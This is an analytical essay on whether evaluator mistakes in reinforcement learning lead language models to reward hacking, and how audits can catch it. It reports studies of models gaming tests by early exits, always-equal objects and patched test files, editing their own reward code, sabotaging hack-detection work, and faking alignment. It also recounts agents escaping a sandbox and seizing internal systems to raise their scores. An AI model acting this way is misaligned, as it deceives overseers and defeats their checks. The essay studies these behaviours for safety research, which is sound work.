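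Eli Tyre and John Wentworth debated the question in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre suggested that feedback rewards a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good, so the model should come to be motivated partly by doing what is good. That motivation would make it less willing to take over the world just to control what its evaluators see.

Wentworth answered that a model can understand a concept without aiming at it. Pretraining alone should give a model a roughly human concept of happiness, but if developers train it hard on people's ratings, Wentworth expects it to aim at the ratings. Wentworth also objects to the word "bias" because it suggests ratings that are slightly off everywhere, which would be tolerable. Wentworth thinks that in many situations people's ratings are predictably very far from what they want.

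Before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining has made the intended reading of a request easy to learn, but it has also taught the model about flattery, exam cheating and employees who tell managers what they want to hear. The argument from pretraining is therefore strongest where honest work is rewarded as much as deception, and weaker where the evaluator consistently rewards deception more.

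### When 1% of prompts reward deception

To see what rare mistakes favour, suppose that fooling the evaluator earns 1 point more than honest work on 1% of training prompts and the same on the other 99%. The developer uses a KL penalty with β = 0.05, and before training the odds of fooling are one in a million.

Suppose first that the model has the same disposition on every prompt, either to do what people ask or to try to win approval. Trying to win approval gains 1 point on 1% of prompts, an average of 0.01 per prompt. Training multiplies the odds of this disposition by exp(0.01 ÷ 0.05), or about 1.22, according to the formula for the best penalized policy.

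If the model can recognize the 1% of prompts on which fooling the evaluator is rewarded, and can behave differently on them, then fooling gains it a full point on each one. Its odds of fooling on those prompts are therefore multiplied by exp(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 485 million.

| What the model can learn | Gain on the prompts affected | Odds multiplied by | Chance of fooling after training |
|---|---|---|---|
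| One disposition for all prompts | 0.01 | 1.22 | 0.00012% on every prompt |
| A different response to the 1% | 1 | 485 million | 99.8% on the 1%, unchanged elsewhere |

Either way, a model that switched completely to fooling would gain the same 0.01 in average reward. The difference comes from the penalty, which applies to the first model's changed behaviour on every prompt but to the second's on only 1% of them. Trying to fool the evaluator would probably also lower the reward on ordinary prompts. If it lost more than about 0.01 points on each, the general disposition to fool would earn less than honesty, and training would make it rarer.

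The calculation therefore suggests that a model is more likely to learn to exploit its evaluator selectively than to develop a general wish to fool it. This fits Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to single out the few simulated users who would reward harmful answers.

The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is the KL penalty. Without it, any average gain makes the general disposition the better strategy, as Cotra claims, although a small gain may take a long time to have an effect. Many developers now use a tiny penalty or none.

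The other assumption is that a general disposition affects the model's outputs on every prompt. Cotra's Alex does honest work almost everywhere and deceives people only when it expects to succeed. A model that had learned only a few special tricks could write the same outputs. A KL penalty compares outputs, so it penalizes both models equally, and both earn the same reward. They would differ only in new situations, where Alex would look for new ways to deceive and the other model would not. We can't tell from the calculation which of them training produces.

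### Learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

Cotra said one kind of persuasive evidence would be for researchers to show that a pretrained model has some ability, train it in a way that rewards using that ability, and correctly predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead. They would have to succeed many times in different areas.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) came fairly close to this kind of test. The researchers used a small language model in place of a fallible human supervisor. The small model labelled examples, and a stronger model trained on its labels, including the wrong ones. They then measured how far the student outperformed its supervisor:

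share of the gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

A student that copied every mistake would score 0. GPT-4, with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Students trained in the ordinary way usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

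Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often, which supports the optimists. But when the researchers simulated mistakes that were easy for the student to predict, the student copied many more of them. The researchers also warned that human mistakes may be unusually easy to imitate, because pretraining data consist largely of human writing.

The supervisors in this experiment made mistakes often, so it did not test rare ones. The student also learned from a fixed set of labels, so it could not search for outputs that would fool the supervisor, the way a policy in reinforcement learning can. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) later gave students a second goal that conflicted with the supervisor's labels. Strong students tended to behave well on questions within the supervisor's knowledge and misbehave on those outside it, the selective pattern predicted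 by the calculation above.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Other experiments have tested whether rewarding a model for cheating on some tasks leads to worse behaviour on others. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, from flattering a user to altering a checklist. The researchers then gave the model a chance to edit the code that computed its own reward, which they had never trained it to do. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. The effect was small, even though the earlier tasks had heavily rewarded cheating.

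A later experiment at Anthropic found much more. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, for example through documents that described them. One was to end the program early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks, and it learned to cheat.

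At about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

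This is the strongest evidence that what a model learns from fooling an evaluator carries over to new situations. It does not show that occasional mistakes have this effect, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model how to exploit them, and by the end the model was cheating most of the time.

Some evidence on lower rates comes from supervised training, in which a model imitates fixed examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct answers with deliberately wrong ones. Broad misbehaviour appeared only when at least about a quarter of the answers were wrong, and in some subject areas only when the share was much larger. When 5% were wrong, the usual tests detected no misbehaviour, although an internal feature linked to villainous characters was already more active.

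These results are some evidence that a model can be trained on a few bad examples without changing its general behaviour. Rare mistakes could still cause broad misbehaviour indirectly if reinforcement learning first made them common, as it did with cheating in two of Khalifa and colleagues' models. Those models were small and their task was a simple puzzle, so it is uncertain how often both steps would occur in a large training run.

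### Changing what the cheating means

In some training runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable and would help them understand their training tasks. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

An earlier result suggested that it might work. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

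The likely explanation is that a model learns something about what kind of assistant would produce the rewarded output. An assistant that cheats against its developer's wishes is untrustworthy and would also do other bad things, while one that cheats with permission is following instructions. Nearly the same rewards and the same cheating led to very different behaviour in other situations. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to an output, and counts against the idea that rewarding a mistake always teaches a model to seek reward.

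The method can also reduce the cheating itself. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained models on programs written to pass only the visible tests. When the training prompts explicitly asked for such programs, the models were less likely to write them later in response to ordinary prompts.

Inoculation prompting works only if the behaviour stays tied to the instruction that permitted it, which does not always happen. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins partly to a reward for following the "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could select. The company first noticed the habit after releasing GPT-5.1. On 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same task.

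OpenAI gave the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet as mentions of the creatures became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training helped the habit spread, because developers reused some of the model's outputs as examples to imitate. GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

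Goblins still appeared mostly in Nerdy responses, which made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere, though some of that difference probably came from the prompt itself, which asked for playful language. The habit was also a matter of style and did not fool anyone. OpenAI did not report how much of the training used the Nerdy prompt. This case shows that rewarding a behaviour under one kind of prompt can affect a model's responses to others, even when the behaviour remains much more common under the original prompt.

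## Do mistakes matter more as models become more capable?

Most of the training experiments described so far used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. They may understate or overstate the problem for larger models, depending on whether exploitation increases with capability, as pessimists expect, or decreases, as optimists expect.

Pessimists expect stronger models to find more evaluator mistakes and to write errors that are harder to spot. They also claim that each exploited mistake does more damage, because people trust stronger models with more. Optimists expect models to succeed honestly more often and evaluators to improve, and they claim that stronger models understand better what people mean. All of these claims could be true at once, so whether mistakes matter more depends on how large each effect is.

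### Finding more mistakes

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published early evidence in 2022. They trained agents of varying ability on flawed rewards in simulations such as traffic control. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and sometimes behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level of ability.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar pattern in language models. They used GRPO to train coding models on competition problems, with test software that a program could exploit in three ways: by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything, ending the tests early, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. The prompts did not mention these weaknesses, so the models had to discover them. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it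 scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on a complete set.

They also showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether weak tests would accept it, and how it could pass them without solving the task. The middle column below gives the share of hacks for which the model answered all three questions clearly.

| Model size | Hacks the model could explain | Hacks among its own programs after training |
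|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but three sizes are too few to locate one. The models may also differ in more than size. The 14-billion model was instruction-tuned, while the 7-billion figures may come from a base model, since they match those the paper gives for one elsewhere. The instruction-tuned 7-billion model could explain 74% of the hacks, almost as many as the larger one. Every model had the same training budget, so the smallest might have found the exploits with more training.

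Understanding the task better did not stop the 14-billion-parameter model from exploiting the tests when doing so earned reward. At step 40 of training, the model's reasoning showed that it took 82% of the fixed hacks for correct solutions. By step 200, it acknowledged that 74% of them were wrong, yet it was writing more hacks than ever.

Better tests mostly stopped the hacking while they were in use. When the researchers switched to the complete tests partway through training, hacks fell from 40% to 6% of the model's programs within 20 steps, but the model could still explain about as many hacks as before. After 80 steps the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and within 22 steps hacks again made up a quarter of its programs, a level that had originally taken 164 steps to reach.

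Other experiments found that larger models exploit mistakes less than smaller ones, or no more. In Li and colleagues' experiment with an AI judge, the larger policy produced fewer errors that the judge accepted, because it could solve more of the problems. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, also found less hacking at larger sizes. The lowest hacking rate, from a model with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward, was still 11.9%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a larger policy did not over-optimize a reward model more than a smaller policy did.

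These results may differ because the exploits required different amounts of skill. Most of the accepted errors in Li and colleagues' runs were empty outputs, which any model can produce, so extra ability mainly helped with honest work. Beigi and colleagues' exploits required some knowledge of how Python tests work. The problems were also difficult. The 14-billion-parameter model's programs never averaged more than 49% on the complete tests, so it had much to gain from cheating. Capability is therefore most likely to increase exploitation when the exploit takes skill and the task is still difficult for the model.

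### Mistakes that are harder to catch

A stronger model's wrong answers can also be more convincing. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models both to solve problems and to check solutions. The checkers saw the problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

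The comparison used problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so this was not because the stronger model failed only on harder problems. Weaker models' solutions often contained contradictions, which made their mistakes easy to spot. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

A checker's J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers it rejects. This checker would therefore have a J of at most 0.17 as a training reward for Qwen3-32B on these problems, and learning would be slow even if the checker's errors were random. But Zhou and colleagues did not train any models on the checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi caution that it is still only a hypothesis that, as policies improve, checkers with a reference answer get worse in the same way.

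Even if a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, the checker will not necessarily accept more of them, because the model also makes fewer mistakes. The table combines the measured rates with invented solve rates and assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer.

| Model and problems | Problems solved | Wrong answers the checker accepts | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
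|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30% | 32% | 43% |
| Stronger model, same problems | 90% | 83% | 8% |
| Stronger model, harder problems | 30% | 83% | 66% |

If the problems stay the same, the optimists are right that honest success can outweigh the checker's decline. Success on fixed tasks can also rise quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) cites a lecture in which Paul Christiano said that AI systems went from acceptably completing under 2% of the freelance jobs in a benchmark to about 40% in a year. The jobs take about ten hours each.

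However, developers have a reason to keep making the tasks harder. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems it always solves. As models improve, the useful problems are increasingly those in the last row, where most accepted answers are wrong. Checkers also reject correct answers more often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhou and colleagues' checkers rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. At the 49% rate, 79% of accepted answers in the last row would be wrong.

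### Do evaluators keep up?

Developers can replace an evaluator with a stronger one, but Zhou and colleagues found that this helped little on the hardest problems and helped less as the models writing the solutions became stronger. Those are the cases where developers would most need a better evaluator. The study compared GPT-4o as a checker with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. On difficult maths, checkers' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

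Reward models do not reliably improve with size either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of responses in which one was good and the other exploited a known weakness. They preferred the good response 68% to 84% of the time on average. In most categories, the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. When the exploit removed expressions of uncertainty, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the good response only 21% of the time.

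These comparisons include models from different developers, so differences in training may have hidden some of the benefit of model size. They also leave out evaluators that can run a program or compare an answer with a known solution. Such checks do not become less accurate just because a wrong answer sounds more convincing.

Methods that reduce cheating in small models may also fail in larger ones. *Consistency training* adjusts a model so that its answers agree with one another. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), it reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but in none of the runs on 70-billion-parameter models, where hacking increased by 23% on average. The study suggests that larger models may exploit rewards more coherently, which would make the behaviour harder to disrupt. But it tested few large models, and the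 same training reliably suppressed the broad misbehaviour described in the previous section in those models.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a general reason to expect exploitation to grow with capability. They call it the proxy compression hypothesis, and it has three parts:

- People care about many features of an output, such as its truth, safety and tone, but an evaluator compresses them into a simple score. Very different outputs can then get the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument.
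- Optimization pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring outputs are easiest to produce, including bad ones.
- When developers update the evaluator as the policy changes, the two can settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Under this hypothesis, exploitation should escalate as policies become more capable. A policy might begin by exploiting surface features such as length or flattery, then fabricate reasoning, then manipulate the judge, and finally tamper with the tests or tools that produce the reward.

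Compression is real, since every evaluator in the earlier sections ignores something that matters. But giving a good output and a bad one the same score does not favour the bad one. The prediction that exploitation will grow depends on bad outputs being easier to produce than good ones, and honest work also becomes easier as models become more capable. The hypothesis does not specify which will become easier faster, so it cannot settle the question by itself.

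The predicted order of escalation is also doubtful. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, small models learned to tamper with a test file while working on a simple arithmetic puzzle, so tampering may depend more on access to the file than on capability. A direct test of the hypothesis would vary how much the evaluator's score leaves out with the policy fixed, then vary the policy's capability with the evaluator fixed. Beigi and colleagues did only part of this, comparing models of different sizes on a single set of flawed tests.

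### Cheating by leading models

Comparing released models is harder, because they differ in much more than capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from four developers the same multi-step tasks, such as searching a large log file for certain records. Each task could be done honestly, but the environment also contained shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight.

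Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but kept the same shortcuts. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks completed correctly | Shortcuts on standard tasks | Shortcuts on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
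| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Across all 13 models, shortcut rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% on the standard tasks and from 1.2% to 22.3% on the harder ones. Capability alone does not explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed about the same share of standard tasks, but o3 had one of the highest shortcut rates and Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest. Among the three Claude models in the table, the shortcut rate rose and then fell as success improved.

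Training seems to matter more than capability. The two DeepSeek models started from the same pretrained model, but R1-Zero, whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning, took shortcuts over 20 times as often as the other on the standard tasks. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. At each of the other three companies, the model trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning also took more shortcuts.

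All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder tasks, although the increases for the two models that started at zero were too small to be significant on their own. This supports the point that a model that behaves well on today's tasks may cheat more when developers train it on tasks nearer the limit of its ability.

When models showed their reasoning, it included an explicit reason for the shortcut in 72% of cases, and usually described the shortcut as an ordinary way to save effort. Some models may not have classified it as cheating, and Thaman's instructions did not forbid it. Changes to the task design, such as protecting the answer files and checking intermediate steps, reduced the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8% without making the models noticeably less successful.

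METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour during its own tests in 2025. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, the cases included models that exploited visible tests, reused stored answers or manipulated the timer that measured their programs' speed. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from different models' cheating rates, because studies differ in how much of the scoring code a model can see and in what counts as cheating.

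### Where rates have fallen

Some newer models cheat less than their predecessors on the same test. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that have no honest solution. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
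|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Graphical interface, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These tasks are impossible, so the newer model cannot have cheated less simply by solving more of them. Either it was more willing to admit failure or it was better at recognizing the test. It also responded much more to the instruction not to cheat, which fits the optimists' view that stronger models are better at following people's intentions. Without that instruction, however, it still cheated on more than a third of the coding tasks.

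OpenAI reported a larger fall in cheating. Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model"* reports that GPT-5.6 cheated at a high rate on a test that tempted models to cheat on hard problems, while GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0.0%. In more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol.

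Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, said he did not find the fall to nearly zero encouraging. One reason for caution is that a developer can train away a known behaviour without changing the tendency that produced it. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a model almost stopped cheating under better tests but soon resumed when the flawed tests returned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also has a section on cases where the model reasoned about how it would be graded.

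Fixed tests may also miss new ways of cheating. Thaman used a set of rules to identify shortcuts and warns that future models may find exploits the rules do not cover. If stronger models use subtler exploits, the measured rate could fall while the true rate stays the same. Outside OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra still cheated occasionally in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Not every kind of misbehaviour has become rarer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often complied with instructions to lie. Anthropic also said, in a report on security incidents, that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The falling rates may therefore reflect growing effort by developers, in which case the rates would not keep falling on their own.

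### When a mistake can be undone

Even if stronger models exploit fewer mistakes, the total damage could grow, because people use these models for more tasks and give them more power. Christiano (2021) calls a setting low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. Developers can then notice bad behaviour and retrain the model before serious harm accumulates. In a high-stakes setting, one decision, or a few in a short period, can do irreversible harm.

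Suppose a company uses a model for a million tasks a year, and one task in 100 million leads to an irreversible disaster. The next model is ten times safer per task, but the company uses it for 100 times as many tasks.

| Model | Risk per task | Tasks per year | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 1% |
| New | 1 in 1 billion | 100 million | 9.5% |

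For ordinary bugs, the new model would be a clear improvement if their rate also fell by a factor of ten. There would be ten times as many bugs in total, but 100 times as much useful work to offset the effort of fixing them. More useful work does not make up for an irreversible disaster in the same way. The calculation also treats failures as independent, which is optimistic if thousands of copies of one model share the same weakness and encounter the same trigger.

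OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was closer to the low-stakes case because the company reversed it within days, although someone who had acted on the model's impulsive advice might not have been able to undo the result. The stakes also stay low only if somebody notices the problem. If stronger models' mistakes are harder to recognize, as Zhou and colleagues found, small harms can accumulate for longer before a developer corrects them.

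Neither a KL penalty nor an average reward distinguishes between the two settings. A policy that cheats on 0.1% of tasks could have the same average reward whether those tasks are routine bug fixes or changes to a security system. In a high-stakes setting, developers therefore need to know where a policy cheats as well as how often.

### Christiano's 2026 warning

Christiano's Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 were mainly about high-stakes failures. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a material risk within six to 18 months. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions about the world that people now make.

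The warning draws on an incident in July 2026. According to Christiano's account, as summarized in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), OpenAI was testing new models in an isolated environment. The models discovered that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, and recognized that evaluators would penalize them if they were caught. They escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts code and AI models, to learn more about how they were being evaluated. In less than a week, they had taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores.

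Christiano argues that training causes this kind of behaviour because strongly rewarding good results encourages both cheating and hiding it. Christiano thinks the same failure in 2028 systems could lead to a permanent loss of human control. More capable agents might treat people as the main obstacle to a high score, then spread to other companies' computers and recruit human allies.

The incident supports the start of this story much more strongly than its end. The agents exploited their evaluation and took unauthorized actions to do it, as pessimists had predicted. But Christiano and Wiblin acknowledge that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to take over completely. Those further steps are predictions about future models.

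Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident, and it says it has since strengthened them. If OpenAI is right, a developer can limit the damage even when a model tries to cheat. But the incident happened during internal testing, where those safeguards evidently did not stop the agents. Protecting only the released product would leave training and testing unprotected, and those are the stages where a model has the most to gain from exploiting its evaluator.

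A sceptic can also question the size of the risk. Infobae, citing Gizmodo, reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and described both figures as personal judgements. In the lectures, Christiano said that building AI as fast as possible would make the chance of a takeover something like a coin toss, but expected the real figure to be much lower because development would be slower. Christiano has no mathematical model for these numbers, and the experiments on evaluator mistakes cannot provide one. The experiments measure how often models cheat where researchers can observe and stop them, but forecasting a takeover also requires knowing what those models could do with more access and whether anyone could intervene in time.

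## Can mistakes be found and corrected in time?

An evaluator's mistake does less harm if the developer corrects it before training makes it common. But the developer first has to discover the mistake, which may never be apparent from the evaluator's own verdicts.

### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues proved three limits on what a developer can learn from the training record. They define the record to include every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It leaves out only independent information about which outputs are correct.

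The proofs compare possible truths that would produce the same record. Suppose half of the accepted sorting programs keep repeated numbers, the other half delete them, and no test contains a repeated number. The programs that delete repeats are errors if the user wants every number kept, while the programs that keep them are errors if the user wants each number listed once. The tests give the same verdicts in both cases, and the training algorithm uses only those verdicts. With the same random choices, training would therefore sample the same programs and make the same updates whichever output the user wants.

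This has three consequences:

- A monitor that uses only the record cannot tell whether accepted errors exist. Its alarm would go off just as often if every accepted output were correct, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- Even a developer who knows that errors exist cannot identify them from the record. Any label a monitor gives an accepted program is right under one truth and wrong under the other.
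- No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. Making the programs that delete repeats rarer removes errors under one truth and correct answers under the other.

A KL penalty does not help find the verifier's mistakes, because it depends only on the policy and the base policy. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not help either.

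Moya and colleagues again assume a fixed verifier with no false negatives. Allowing false negatives would not weaken the limits, since it only adds possible truths. Their most important assumption is that the developer cannot rule out either truth. In the sorting example, a person could rule one out by reading the prompt and seeing that repeated numbers should stay. The researchers accept that such knowledge can defeat their argument. Monitoring can therefore work, but only with knowledge of the task that the verdicts do not contain.

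### Correcting the updates with audits

This knowledge comes from audits, in which someone properly checks an accepted output and records whether it is correct. Moya and colleagues use the audit results to correct each training step. As before, let v be the step that raises total acceptance fastest, and let w be the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest.

Subtracting w from the step would make errors rarer, but it could also make correct answers rarer, because both depend on the same parameters. The researchers therefore remove the part of w that points along v, and subtract a multiple of the rest:

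correction = −λ × [w − (w · v ÷ ‖v‖²) × v]

Here λ sets the correction's strength. The correction is at right angles to v, so for a small step it does not change how fast total acceptance grows. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers. Errors become rarer overall if the correction reduces them faster than the reward increases them. The guarantee assumes that the audits cover all the errors the policy produces, although partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors give the correction roughly the right direction.

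The researchers tested the method on the digit task described earlier, in which a model could earn the reward by copying a mostly wrong hint. The results after training are averages of five runs.

| Training | Correct outputs | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, no audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing 25% of accepted outputs | 95.2% | 4.4% |
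| GRPO, auditing 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, auditing 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took only about 72 audits per run. Subtracting w without removing the part along v worked about as well by the end, but correctness rose more slowly at first.

These results are impressive, but the errors were common from the start, which made them easy to find. Each run sampled 320 outputs. If one output in 10,000 had been an error, a run would have had about a 3% chance of sampling one, and the audits would usually have found nothing to correct.

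### Why random audits miss rare errors

If a share e of outputs are accepted errors, the probability that n random audits miss all of them is

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Share of outputs that are accepted errors | Chance that 1,000 audits find none | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 300 |
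| 1 in 10 | practically zero | about 30 |

Finding no errors in 1,000 audits is weak evidence of safety, because it would happen about 5% of the time even if 0.3% of outputs were errors. A developer can do somewhat better by auditing only accepted outputs. If the evaluator accepts a fifth of all outputs, an error that makes up one output in 10,000 makes up one accepted output in 2,000, but 1,000 audits would still miss it 61% of the time.

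Auditing the policy's current outputs throughout training helps more, because an error becomes easier to find as it spreads. Suppose an error starts as one in 10,000 accepted outputs and doubles in frequency every 20 steps, while the developer audits ten accepted outputs per step. The developer has a 95% chance of finding a case by the time the error reaches about 1% of accepted outputs. That takes about 1,340 audits, while the same chance would take 30,000 audits before training. The developer then has about 130 steps before the error makes up half of the accepted outputs.

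An error that spreads faster leaves the developer much less time to correct it. If it doubles every two steps, it reaches 8% or 9% of accepted outputs before the developer has the same chance of finding it, and about seven steps later it reaches half.

This approach also relies on the early errors being harmless. In the slower example, a policy with 256 accepted outputs per step would have made about 77 of these errors by the time the developer had a 95% chance of finding one. That is tolerable if each error is a buggy practice program, but not if an agent in training has access to real systems and one of the errors does irreversible harm.

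### Choosing which outputs to audit

Developers can get more from a limited number of audits by checking the outputs that training is about to reinforce most. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) starts with the groups that have the fewest passing outputs, because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass with a hack, by writing its own test function. At the start, 24% of its outputs were hacks. At each step, the researchers could audit a third of the passing outputs. When they audited individual outputs at random, hacks made up 46% to 56% of the model's outputs late in the 40-step runs. When they first audited the groups of outputs with the fewest passes, hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. This also took about half as many audits, because the budget shrank as fewer hacks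 passed.

The size of the penalty for a hack mattered too. If all the passing outputs in a group are hacks and an audit only lowers their reward to that of a failed program, every output in the group has the same reward and the policy learns nothing from it. The researchers instead set the reward for a caught hack as far below that of a failed program as the reward for a pass was above it. This reversed the advantages, so training made the hacks less likely. With the milder correction, auditing the groups with the fewest passes was no better than auditing groups at random.

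On the arithmetic puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues had used, random audits reduced hacking when the researchers increased the penalty to make up for unchecked hacks. But models trained this way were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new puzzles than models trained with the targeted audits. The large, infrequent penalties made the training updates noisier.

Targeted audits might help with rare errors on hard prompts, where an error may be the only output that passes. But neither experiment tested this, because hacks made up about a quarter of outputs at the start of both. The method also assumes that the developer has a reliable stronger check.

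### Searching for errors deliberately

A developer can also look for errors the policy has not yet produced. Zhang's audit before training sampled ordinary programs, so it mostly found mistakes the model already made. Fuzzing, a method from software testing, instead generates many unusual inputs to expose bugs.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed three deliberately flawed verifiers, which checked arithmetic answers, small Python functions and tool calls (structured commands to other software). One bug made the arithmetic verifier accept any response whose first number was correct, even if the final answer was wrong. Ray ran each case through a flawed verifier and a stricter one, and looked for outputs that only the flawed one accepted.

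| Verifier | Wrong outputs the flawed version accepted | Wrong outputs the strict version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 55.7% | 0% |

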